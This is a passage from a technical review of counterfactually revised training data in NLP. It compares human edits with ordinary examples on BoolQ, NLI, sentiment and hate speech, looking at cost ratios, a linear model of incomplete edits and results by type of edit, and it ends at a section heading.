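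One seed question is whether there will be a season 4 of the television series *Da Vinci's Demons*, and the answer is no. The edited versions include whether there was a season 3 and whether there will be *no* season 4, both with the answer yes. Khashabi and colleagues also tried a paraphrasing program, which would have cost almost nothing. It produced questions with the same answer, such as "Is there a season four of da vinci demons?", but these did not make the model more accurate.

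Three other workers then answered each question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph". To save time, they saw all the questions about a passage together. The researchers dropped questions without a clear majority answer and those that most workers thought couldn't be answered from the passage. In another round, workers saw each question by itself, because an edited question may make sense only next to the original.

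To compare costs, let a new question cost 1 unit and a revision cost *r* units, so that *r* is the cost ratio. A cluster of *c* questions contains one seed and *c* − 1 revisions. The budget *b* needed for *C* clusters is therefore

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)*C*

The table shows how many questions a budget of 1,500 units buys in clusters of four. Without revisions, it buys 1,500 questions.

| Cost ratio *r* | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Questions |
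|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1,154 | 4,615 |
| 0.33 | 1.99 | 754 | 3,015 |
| 0.6 | 2.80 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 375 | 1,500 |

At a ratio of 0.33, revision doubles the number of questions but halves the number of seeds. Larger clusters would yield more questions for the same budget, but never more than 1/*r* per unit of budget, which is about 3 at a ratio of 0.33 and 1.7 at 0.6.

Khashabi and colleagues trained a large RoBERTa model on five random samples for each setting. They tested on the original BoolQ test questions, 339 expert-edited questions from the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, and 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading comprehension dataset.

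They began with the two extreme cost ratios. If revisions are free (*r* = 0), the comparison is between 1,000 seeds alone and the same seeds plus revisions, up to 4,000 questions in total. Accuracy rose steadily as the clusters grew. If revisions cost as much as new questions (*r* = 1), the same money buys about 3,700 unrelated questions or about 950 clusters of four, and cluster size made no difference on two of the three test sets.

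The parity at *r* = 1 is less certain because the baseline may not have been entirely ordinary data. The researchers built the dataset of unrelated questions by drawing one question from each cluster, but they did not specify whether they always drew the seed, so some of the questions may have been revisions.

With a budget of 1,500, revised examples outperformed ordinary ones at cost ratios up to about 0.6. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain at that ratio. The introduction reports 9% on the expert-edited questions and 4.5% on MultiRC, while the graph's caption reports 3% to 5%. At a ratio of 0.33, the reported gains are about 10% and 5%. There are only 260 MultiRC questions, so a gain of 4.5 points is about 12 questions.

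Revisions can produce these gains without being more informative than new questions. If the two are about equally useful, as the result at *r* = 1 suggests, cheaper revisions help because the same money buys more of them. An extra 600 questions can make a large difference when a model starts with only 1,500.

The method's value depends on the real cost ratio, which Khashabi and colleagues had to guess. They spent $0.20 per question on their own dataset. They didn't know what BoolQ had cost, so they assumed that writing a question typically costs $0.60, which gives a ratio of 0.33. If a new question cost less than about $0.33, the ratio would be above 0.6. BoolQ fits the assumption poorly, since its questions came from Google searches and nobody had to pay for writing them. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes workers write questions about a given passage.

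They also trained models on the full datasets. The ordinary BoolQ training set has 9,427 questions and the expanded one has 9,727, so the two are nearly equal in size. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Training questions | BoolQ | Crowd-edited BoolQ | Expert-edited BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Seeds and revisions | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Both sets combined | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

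Seeds and revisions gave better results on MultiRC and on questions that the same crowd had edited. They did worse on the original BoolQ questions and slightly worse on the expert edits, which were the researchers' chosen measure of robustness. These results are weaker evidence of robustness than those from the small-budget experiments. The combined set did best on everything except the original BoolQ questions, but it is twice as large.

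### How long editing takes

In NLI, the cost ratio appears to be much less favourable. Bowman and colleagues' annotators were no faster when given a sentence to edit than when given empty text boxes. Either way, they took 3 to 4 minutes to produce three hypotheses, or 60 to 80 seconds each, which implies a cost ratio of about 1.

These annotators, though, started from an unlabeled sentence rather than a finished example. Someone who revises a labeled pair must first understand why the label is correct and then find a small change that reverses it, which could easily take longer. In the pilots of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, revising a sentence took about 4 minutes, three to four times as long as Bowman's annotators needed to write a hypothesis. The workers and texts were different, so this comparison is rough. If the ratio were 3, one seed and its four revisions would cost as much as 13 ordinary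 examples.

Each version of Bowman's task produced 8,500 training examples at a similar pace, so the edited and written datasets match in number and time. The researchers trained RoBERTa first on one of the datasets and then on each of the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. They also tested the NLI models directly on MNLI and trained other models on the hypotheses alone. The last column shows how well these hypothesis-only models did on validation examples from their own dataset, where a high score is a sign of artifacts.

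| How annotators started | SuperGLUE average | MNLI accuracy (%) | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text boxes | 72.2 | 81.5 | 57.9 |
| Copy of the premise | 69.6 | 79.8 | 40.4 |
| Similar sentence | 70.3 | 82.6 | 45.1 |

Without any NLI training, the SuperGLUE average was 67.3. Editing removed much of the information about labels from the hypotheses, but the resulting data was less useful for learning other tasks. The order of the work should, if anything, have favoured editing, because the annotators wrote from scratch first and had received more feedback by the time they edited. Bowman and colleagues suggest that an open-ended prompt encourages creativity that is worth some artifacts.

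Estimates of editing time have hardly changed since. *BC Protocol* (2026) puts manual counterfactual rewriting at about 4 to 5 minutes per sample. It proposes collecting the alternatives that two experts raise while they discuss a case, which should take almost no extra effort, but it presents this saving as an untested hypothesis.

### Equal numbers of NLI examples

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactually revised examples with an equal number of ordinary ones, using the NLI data that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected. They trained RoBERTa separately on the seeds and revisions (8,300 pairs in total), on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 seeds alone, then tested it on 20,000 pairs from MNLI. They drew five different samples of ordinary pairs, trained 20 times on each training set with randomly chosen settings, and compared the medians.

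Training on the seeds and revisions together gave better results than training on the seeds alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Comparing only with the seeds would have made revision look successful. Results were also similar on most categories of two collections of challenge examples, although the revisions worsened performance on examples that test negation.

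The revised pairs repeat much of their wording. The table shows how many distinct word sequences Huang and colleagues counted in each training set.

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 seeds and revisions | 1,700 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

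About 6,600 revisions added 21,000 new four-word sequences to the seeds. The ordinary set, which has the same number of additional pairs, contains 38,700 more of these sequences than the seeds. By this measure, a revision adds a little over half as much new text as an ordinary example.

That may explain why the revisions had no advantage, but the researchers did not test it, for example by training on ordinary pairs with equally repetitive wording. The counts also allow another interpretation, since models trained on the ordinary pairs did no better on MNLI even though those pairs contained 42% more distinct four-word sequences. Either this variety matters little, or the revisions made up for the lack of it by teaching the model something that ordinary pairs don't.

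Huang and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing revisions as training data under the usual instructions has no obvious value if an edit takes as long as writing a new example, as the work of Bowman and colleagues suggests. They also read the BoolQ results as evidence that revision brings little benefit once size and cost are equal. Khashabi and colleagues see the same parity as an advantage for people who can't get more seeds, for example because they work in a language with little data or have only a few questions from real users. The two readings are compatible because revisions are a reasonable substitute when new examples are unavailable, even though parity gives no reason to prefer them when new examples are easy to get.

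### Small datasets and stronger models

Whether edited or ordinary data works better may also depend on how much data there is. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on growing amounts of edited NLI data and on equal amounts of ordinary SNLI data, and tested it on MNLI. The edited data gave higher accuracy below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the model's accuracy with edited data levelled off, and the ordinary data gave better results.

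They attribute this to the limited variety of people's edits. Additional ordinary examples reveal more of the features that determine the label, whereas additional revisions tend to repeat the same few kinds of change. Huang and colleagues used 8,300 examples, well past the crossing point, so the two studies are compatible even though only one found an advantage for small edited datasets.

On BoolQ, edited and ordinary data worked about equally well at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited data worsened performance on MultiRC. Joshi and He suspect that the model overfitted to the kinds of edit in the data. Their result is hard to reconcile with the full-size experiment by Khashabi and colleagues, in which the edited dataset raised MultiRC accuracy by 6.2 points. The use of different measures could partly explain the discrepancy. Joshi and He used F1 instead of accuracy because about 63%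 of these MultiRC questions have the same answer.

Joshi and He also compared BERT with RoBERTa, which had more pretraining. The table gives accuracy (%) on MNLI, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 59.7 ± 0.3 | 73.8 ± 1.2 |
| Seeds and revisions | 60.2 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 1.1 |

BERT's gain of 0.5 points is smaller than the variation between runs, so revisions may not have helped it. RoBERTa, the stronger model, lost 3.8 points. Joshi and He suggest that a model with better pretraining can already learn from the few ordinary examples that contradict a spurious pattern. For instance, if 5% of the hypotheses with a negation are entailed, RoBERTa may learn from them what BERT would need revisions to learn.

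The size of RoBERTa's loss is uncertain, because Huang and colleagues used the same revisions and a model of the same family and found rough parity. The choice of ordinary examples may explain some of the difference between these results. In a smaller experiment with 1,400 training examples, Joshi and He tested their models on edited pairs of all types. Their original ordinary sample gave 67.8%, but five other samples averaged 64.9%. The choice of ordinary sample can therefore shift a comparison by about 3 points, at least when the training set is this small.

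The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the choice of data. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised accuracy by 14.1 points with ordinary data and by 9.8 points with revised examples.

### Why sentiment may be different

Revisions did better on sentiment most likely because sentiment examples share a vocabulary of praise and blame, which NLI lacks. A model needs many different examples to learn entailment, so repeated text is a greater disadvantage in NLI.

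The datasets also differ in how much they repeat. The film reviews have one revision per seed, so half of the training texts are independent. The NLI data has four revisions per seed, so an edited set has only a fifth as many independent examples as an ordinary set of the same size. Repetition could also contribute to the learning curves of Joshi and He. Their experiment with 1,400 examples, half of them seeds, favoured edited data once it included every type of edit. An experiment with one revision per seed at the full size would help separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the task.

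Some of the contrast between the sentiment and NLI results may instead come from the models used. The clearest gains on sentiment were for BERT and for models with no pretraining, while the discouraging NLI results came mostly from RoBERTa. Lu and colleagues found no clear advantage in training RoBERTa on the edited film reviews over training it on the originals alone.

If revised examples outperformed an equal number of ordinary ones, that advantage would not carry over to a comparison at equal cost. Film reviews come with star ratings, so ordinary labeled examples are almost free, while each revision cost Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton $0.65 before any checking. Revising reviews is worth the money only if it teaches a model something that a much larger number of ordinary reviews can't.

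### Models of 2025 and 2026

No published experiment appears to compare human revisions with equally many, or equally expensive, ordinary text examples on the language models of 2025 and 2026. Recent work mostly tests edits written by language models, and often returns to comparing original examples plus edits with the originals alone. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) trains BERT on 500 examples, with and without their edited versions. *Macro* (2026) also adds edits to the full training data. In that experiment, training on the original data alone brought most of the improvement, and edits from one competing method lowered accuracy on both datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%. This shows that extra data does not always help, but a comparison with the original data alone cannot show whether good edits are better than more ordinary data.

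*CF-VLM* (2025), which trains models on images and text, uses 10,000 pairs for each method. But it compares edits with automatic augmentation and other synthetic data, not with newly collected pairs. Its human-edited set also has only 2,000 pairs, resampled to reach 10,000.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) started with a small ELECTRA model trained on SNLI. GPT-5-mini edited the premises of 14,631 pairs whose hypotheses contained telltale phrases such as "nobody is". After further training on these edits, their originals and an equal amount of other SNLI data, the model labeled both versions of a pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

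The experiment had no control that received the same amount of further training on ordinary pairs only. The model had already been trained on all of SNLI, so more ordinary pairs would probably not have produced a gain of 17.5 points. A bigger limitation is that the test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, and the model was not tested on another source such as MNLI. The gain may therefore be partly specific to this kind of edit.

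*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in predicting deaths in hospital, about 3,000 counterfactual examples brought a model close to the performance it reached after direct training on 41,886 examples. But the 3,000 examples were used to train a second model, which wrote additional context for the first. Because the two systems differed as well as the data, the fourteenfold reduction in training examples can't be credited to the counterfactual examples alone.

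Experiments on multiple-choice questions provide evidence about the value of close contrasts. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained language models on wrong answers marked as wrong. During a critical phase of training, these models improved much more per example than models trained only on correct answers, and plausible wrong answers had more influence than implausible ones. A correct answer and a plausible wrong one resemble an edited pair because a small difference decides the label. However, they are not minimal edits of each other, and the training method differs from the one researchers use with revised examples.

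*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) provides a design that the missing experiment could follow. The researchers started with 10,000 SNLI training examples and replaced up to 500 per label with other data, including new examples written by a language model, while keeping the total fixed. They tested the resulting models on unfamiliar NLI datasets, divided into a harder and an easier group. The table gives average accuracy (%).

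| Training data | GPT-4o-mini, harder | GPT-4o-mini, easier | Gemini 2.0 Flash, harder | Gemini 2.0 Flash, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| 10,000 SNLI examples | 59.6 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Some replaced with simple new examples | 58.8 | 83.3 | 64.4 | 83.6 |
| Some replaced with complex new examples | 60.9 | 82.2 | 68.7 | 83.5 |

Training on ordinary examples lowered accuracy on the harder datasets by 5.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0 points for Gemini. Better examples recovered only part of that loss. A fair test of revisions on such models must therefore also include the same model with no additional training, since revisions could beat ordinary examples and still lower accuracy.

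Both models also scored much higher than the kind used in the original experiments. A large RoBERTa model trained on all of SNLI scored 42.6% on the harder datasets and 76.9% on the easier ones. Stacey and colleagues conclude that such models are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. The comparison of BERT and RoBERTa gives some sign that the benefit of revisions shrinks as models improve. If it does, results from the older models are weak evidence of how much current ones would gain.

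Language models also change the cost ratio. They can write revisions and new examples equally cheaply, so the ratio may again be close to 1. The remaining costs are checking and training. Stacey and colleagues had the model label each generated example eight times and kept only those that got the same label every time. When the examples were complex, this filtering raised accuracy on the harder datasets by 2.3 points. Training GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples cost them about $5, whatever the source of the examples.

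## When editors change only some of the relevant features

Suppose a classifier learns from two sentences, "The book is good", labeled positive, and "The movie is boring", labeled negative. An editor reverses the first by inserting "not", giving "The book is not good", and the second by replacing "boring", giving "The movie is fascinating". He He (2022), in the lecture *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, used these four sentences to show how good edits can damage a classifier. The table gives the weights of a naive Bayes classifier before and after adding the revisions to the training data.

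| Training sentences | book | movie | good | boring | fascinating | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two originals | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Originals and revisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Each weight equals the share of positive sentences that contain the word minus the share of negative sentences that do. The revisions reduce the weights of "book" and "movie" to zero, as they should. They also reduce the weight of "good" to zero, because the editor left the word in place and it now appears once with each label. The classifier therefore gives "The meal is good" a score of zero. It gives "The movie is not boring" a clearly negative score because "not" and "boring" each contribute −0.5.

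Joshi and He object to counterfactual revision in general because it can make relevant words look irrelevant. A relevant word that editors leave unchanged appears in the training data with both labels, just as an irrelevant one does. In their NLI example, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor turns the hypothesis that the two children are eating something into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", though changing "two" to "three" would have worked just as well. A model trained on many edits of the verb may learn to compare verbs and overlook numbers, which ordinary data could have taught it to use.

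Editors are told to change as little as possible, so they are likely to leave some relevant features unchanged. For example, an editor who has flipped the label by changing the verb is supposed to make no further changes.

### Edits as shifts

The linear model of Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues assumed that editors change everything relevant to the label. Joshi and He drop that assumption. In their model the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it determines the average values of two groups of features, the robust features **x**ᵣ and the spurious features **x**ₛ:

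**x**ᵣ ~ *N*(*y***μ**ᵣ, σᵣ²*I*),  **x**ₛ ~ *N*(*y***μ**ₛ, σₛ²*I*)

Robust features thus average **μ**ᵣ in positive texts and −**μ**ᵣ in negative ones, with independent random variation around these averages. Spurious features follow the same pattern with averages **μ**ₛ and −**μ**ₛ, but their relation to the label can change in new data. A least-squares fit to the original data cannot distinguish the two groups. If every variance is 1 and both mean vectors have length 1, the fitted weights are **μ**ᵣ/3 and **μ**ₛ/3. The ideal model, which ignores spurious features, has weights **μ**ᵣ/2 and 0.

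An edit adds a vector to the text. The best edit shifts the robust features by −2*y***μ**ᵣ and leaves the spurious ones unchanged, so a positive text with robust features near **μ**ᵣ ends up near −**μ**ᵣ, like a typical negative text. This shift makes the revision most typical of its new label. Joshi and He describe it as the shift that makes the new label most probable, but a larger shift would make that label more probable still.

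As in the earlier linear model, the spurious features then have no covariance with the label or the robust features, because they average **μ**ₛ in positive originals and −**μ**ₛ in positive revisions. Least squares therefore gives the spurious features no weight and gives the robust features exactly the weights of the ideal model.

Suppose editors change only some of the robust features, and let **μ**₁ be the mean of those they change. The argument about spurious features applies unchanged to the robust features they leave alone, so those also get a weight of zero. Let *a* be the squared length of **μ**₁. Since **μ**ᵣ has length 1, *a* lies between 0 and 1, and if all the robust features are equally informative, it is the fraction of them that editors change. The fitted weights are **μ**₁/(1 + *a*) on the edited features and zero on everything else.

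### How much the edits have to cover

Joshi and He compare this model with one trained on unedited data, using new data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label. They define the error as the average squared difference between a model's score and the ideal model's score. Incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits if *a* is below 0.5. Their Proposition 1 gives this threshold as (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, because of a slip in the proof.

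Without edits, the weights miss the ideal ones by **μ**ᵣ/6 on the robust features and **μ**ₛ/3 on the spurious ones. This contributes 1/18 and 1/9 to the error, for a total of 1/6. With incomplete edits, expanding the square gives the average squared ideal score, plus the average squared score of the trained model, minus twice the average of their product:

1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − 2*a*/(1 + *a*) = (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*))

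This equals 1/6 when *a* is 0.5. In the published proof, the last term on the left is *a* instead of 2*a*/(1 + *a*), because Joshi and He set the covariance between edited and unedited robust features to zero. Those features are independent among texts with the same label, but they vary together across all texts because both depend on the label, much as films with praised acting tend to have praised plots. A model that uses only the edited features is therefore closer to the ideal model than the published formula implies. The table compares the two versions. The error without edits is 0.17 in every row.

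| Share edited (*a*) | Error with incomplete edits | Error by the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The objection still holds after the correction. Editing a quarter of the relevant information still nearly doubles the error, while editing four fifths cuts it by two thirds. But when the share edited is between 0.5 and 0.767, the proposition gives the wrong answer, because incomplete edits in that range are better than none.

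The threshold also depends on how misleading the ordinary data is. If the squared length of **μ**ₛ is *s* instead of 1, the error without edits is *s*/(2(2 + *s*)) and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *s*). Editors have to cover 80% of the relevant information to reduce the error when spurious features are weak (*s* = 0.25), but only 25% when they are strong (*s* = 3). If *s* is 1 but the spurious association is reversed in the new data, the threshold drops from a half to an eighth. Narrow edits can therefore reduce error when a dataset is badly biased and increase it when the dataset is nearly clean.

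Fan and colleagues call the problem myopia and analyze it using Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. They measure the angle between a classifier's weights and the ideal weights. With unit variances, their formulas also give a threshold of 1/(1 + *s*), which is good evidence for the corrected figure. Qiu and colleagues show that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, also favors edited features over unedited ones, so the effect isn't limited to least squares.

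Fan and colleagues use the result to explain why edits help more with sentiment than with NLI. They reason that *a* is large when an editor reverses a review's verdict and small when an editor changes one detail of a hypothesis. This is plausible, but nobody can measure *a* for real text.

### Training on one type of edit

Joshi and He could not list the robust features of real sentences, so they used the form of the edit instead. They used linguistic rules to sort the edits in two existing datasets into six perturbation types. The datasets were the NLI pairs of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton and the BoolQ questions of Khashabi and colleagues. The counts include both the seed examples and their revisions.

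| Perturbation type | Example | NLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | adding "not" to "A dog is fetching anything" | 200 | 683 |
| Number | "many children" to "three children" | 344 | 414 |
| Word replacement | "swimming" to "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | "The man" to "The tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | removing "lazy" from "The lazy person" | 562 | 44 |
| Phrase replacement | "saw the director" to "had just met the director" | 2,760 | 1,866 |

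For NLI, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and their 700 revisions, all of a single type, and tested it on edited pairs of every type. Only three types had enough examples for training. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. An appendix reports another set of results, in which those for ordinary data are averaged over five samples. Each cell of the table gives accuracy (%) in the main experiment, followed by the figure from the appendix.

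| Training data | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 71.4 | 76.8 / 73.8 | 74.4 / 69.1 | 69.3 / 66.8 | 65.8 / 63.6 |
| Word replacement | 79.7 / 81.8 | 68.6 / 74.0 | 71.5 / 74.9 | 69.9 / 72.4 | 66.0 / 68.8 | 61.8 / 67.0 |
| Insertion | 67.8 / 71.1 | 79.3 / 79.0 | 70.5 / 71.7 | 66.3 / 68.2 | 55.0 / 57.8 | 69.8 / 68.8 |
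| Phrase replacement | 77.1 / 77.2 | 76.4 / 76.6 | 75.3 / 75.4 | 71.3 / 70.8 | 66.8 / 67.3 | 70.2 / 70.4 |

Training on insertions shows the predicted pattern most clearly. The model scored 79.3% on insertions but 55.0% on negation, 14.3 points below the model trained on ordinary pairs. It beat that model on deletions, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements transferred well to other types of edit. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the category, since replacing a phrase can involve many of the same changes as replacing a word.

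The main experiment also suggests that training on word replacements is worse than training on ordinary data for all five unseen types, but in the appendix, word and phrase replacements both beat the average ordinary sample on every type. Only insertions still did worse than ordinary data, on four of the six types. The gap on negation remained large, at 9.0 points, but that test set has only 80 examples, so the gap is about seven answers. Models do perform best on the type of edit they were trained on, at least for word replacements and insertions. The evidence that training on a narrow set of edits is worse than training on none is strong only for insertions, one of the three types of training edit.

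### Diluting the edits with ordinary data

A model trained only on edited BoolQ questions did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He used a different design for this experiment. They replaced part of a training set of 9,427 questions so that 683 questions came from edits of one type. The table shows accuracy (%) on edited questions.

| Training data | Word | Negation | Phrase | Number | Insertion |
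|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| With word replacements | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| With negations | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| With phrase replacements | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

Here, training on one type of edit usually improved accuracy on types the model had never seen. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on phrase replacements by 11.8 points, more than training on phrase replacements did. Training on negation caused the only losses, of 2.6 points on word replacements and 2.2 points on phrase replacements.

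The amount of ordinary data probably accounts for much of the difference from NLI. Joshi and He checked this with 7,000 NLI examples, of which 10% were edits of one type. Training with insertions now gave 77.3% accuracy on negation, the same as training on ordinary data. No type of edit used in training lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points on any type tested. Across all edited pairs, training with edits raised accuracy from 71.4% to between 72.9% and 73.4%.

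In the linear model, mixing in ordinary data reduces the damage from incomplete edits, but it also reduces the edits' effect on spurious features. If nine tenths of the examples show a feature with its usual label and one tenth show it with the opposite one, the feature keeps 80% of its covariance with the label. This is true whether the feature is a relevant one that editors overlooked or a spurious one.

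### Adding more types

A better remedy would be edits that cover more of the relevant features. Joshi and He tested this by adding types of edits while keeping the NLI training set at 1,400 examples. They began with insertions alone, then added word replacements, phrase replacements and finally the remaining types. Accuracy on MNLI, which contains no edits, rose as they added types. With all types included, the model was more accurate on MNLI than one trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs.

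This is the most direct evidence that variety helps on unfamiliar data, and it controls for size. But it does not separate the effect of variety from the quality of each type, because the sequence began with insertions, the type that transferred worst in the other experiment. Replacing half of the insertions with word replacements might have raised accuracy even if word replacements alone would have done just as well. Testing each type alone on MNLI, or adding the types in another order, would have helped to distinguish the two effects.

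Simply collecting more edits is no substitute for variety, as the learning curves of Joshi and He suggested.

### Several different edits of one example

Editors could also revise the same seed in several ways. He He's lecture gives examples for the premise "I love dogs". Negating the sentence produces a contradiction, "I don't love dogs". But "I don't fear dogs" and "I don't love dog-haters" are labeled entailment, and "You don't love dogs" is neutral. A model trained on all of these has to use the subject, verb and object as well as "don't".

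Qiu and colleagues tried something similar with the NLI data, where each seed has up to four revisions that differ in which sentence the editor changed and which label resulted. They trained T5 with one to four revisions per seed and compared this with training on 20,000 ordinary examples. The table reports accuracy (%), and its average covers five unfamiliar test sets, including both halves of MNLI and a stress test based on word overlap.

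| Training data | Examples | MNLI | Word-overlap test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One revision per seed | 3,300 | 66.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Two | 4,900 | 68.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| Three | 6,400 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| Four | 8,300 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 64.5 |
| Ordinary examples | 20,000 | 70.6 | 52.9 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that diversity is an efficient way to improve generalization. The training set grew with the number of revisions, though, so the rise from 58.6% to 64.5% may be partly or even mainly due to size. The comparison with 20,000 ordinary examples is more impressive, since the edited set was less than half as large. But 86% of the edited set's advantage in the average comes from the word-overlap test, and the results on MNLI were less than a point apart.

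Revising each original example many times can't make up for having few of them. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) found that edited chest X-rays lacked variety when few labeled images were available to edit, and that images generated from scratch gave better results in that case.

### Choosing which edits to request

In hate speech, an editor can often make a text harmless by changing only its target. One annotator revised "Lets talk about the antithesis of hard work: immigrants" by replacing the last word with "my brother". The insult then appears with both labels, and only the reference to immigrants distinguishes the hateful version. If most edits are like this, a classifier may learn to treat any mention of a minority as hateful. Someone who knows which features a task depends on could ask editors to change each of them.

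*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested for this on posts that mention women or minorities, only some of them hateful or sexist. Replacing part of BERT's training data with revisions improved its overall performance but made it flag more harmless posts. For sexism, the false positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.37, while the share of sexist posts it missed fell from 0.64 to 0.33. For hate speech, the false positive rate rose from 0.36 to 0.43, while the share of hateful posts it missed fell from 0.44 to 0.24.

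By contrast, training on revised examples lowered BERT's false positive rate from 0.24 to 0.08 on HateCheck, a collection of test cases written to expose weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. BERT now correctly classified texts such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because 55% of the hate speech edits change emotional words, so the classifier learned about more than the names of groups.

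They then compared types of edit, with edits making up 20% of the training data. On HateCheck, training on edits to gender and identity words produced the highest false positive rates for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, an equal mixture of these and other edits lowered the rate without lowering the F1 score, which agrees with Sen and colleagues' earlier finding that a mixture worked best. For sexism, the edits that gave the best overall scores also produced the most false positives, so the choice is harder.

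A program can choose the edits instead. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, used Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences according to a requested type of edit. People labeled 100 edited sentences from film reviews, and a second classifier, trained on those, labeled 900 more. In one version, the researchers steered generation toward edits whose labels were most uncertain. Steering lowered the error rate from 13.1% to 10.4% on Yelp, from 17.2% to 12.9% on Amazon and from 13.6% to 11.9% on tweets, but left it at 7.2% on IMDb. The procedure was otherwise the same and used 1,000 edits with or without steering, so the gains came from the choice of edits.

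Balashankar and colleagues also removed one of eight types of edit at a time from training and tested on the removed type. Error rates rose from about 2% to between 5.0% for insertions and 13.3% for phrase replacements. With no edits in training, error rates were between 17.4% and 21.4%. Training on seven types therefore considerably reduced errors on the eighth, as one would expect from the linear model when edits cover most of the relevant features.

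The breadth of edits matters, but so does checking them. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. A model trained on original data classified 62.8% of edited test examples correctly. Adding edits based on a word list raised this only to 64.1%. Freely prompted edits raised it to 68.7%, and those that had also passed checks on the intended aspect raised it to 74.6%. The checks added slightly more than the switch from a word list to free prompting. Because the test examples were themselves edited, the test favors models trained on edits.

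### Prompting people to vary their edits

Human editors may repeat themselves because the same changes come to mind first. In *CORE* (2022), crowd workers revised 200 MNLI examples with or without the help of sentences that a search system had retrieved as possible counterfactuals. Those who saw the sentences changed the original text much more. The normalized edit distance, which is 0 for identical texts, rose from 0.48 to 0.77, and a measure of shared word sequences fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

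Both measures compare a revision with its own original, so the results show that workers changed more of each sentence. The researchers interpret this as greater diversity, but a worker who rewrote everything in the same way each time would score just as well. Larger changes also lose some of the benefit of an edited pair, because fewer irrelevant words appear with both labels when the revision shares little with the original. The researchers did not train a model on these human edits in the experiment, so it is unknown whether the larger changes are worthwhile.

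### Penalties for relying on edited words

Joshi and He suggest that training could also limit how much a model relies on the features that editors changed. Fan and colleagues added losses to training, and Qiu and colleagues used a contrastive loss. Both methods aim to make the model use the unedited features again. On human edits, their gains were mostly between one and three points.

Fan and colleagues found larger gains where the edits were probably narrower. With two sets of automatically generated film review edits, their training losses raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on unfamiliar reviews from 81.6% to 87.5% and from 83.8% to 88.8%. Yet RoBERTa reached 90.3% when trained on the seed reviews alone, so the losses undid much, but not all, of the harm from adding the edits.

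Fan and colleagues also examined individual mistakes. RoBERTa trained on the human edits tended to misclassify sentences whose sentiment depends on their structure, such as one that calls a film predictable and then praises its style and depth. The model trained on original reviews gave this sentence a 99% probability of being positive. Training on edited pairs changed the prediction to negative, at 52%, and using the added losses changed it back to positive, at 78%. The researchers chose the five sentences they discuss, so these examples don't show how common the problem is. The pattern makes sense, though, because editors told to make minimal changes replace words far more readily than they restructure sentences.

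## Artifacts that the edits introduce

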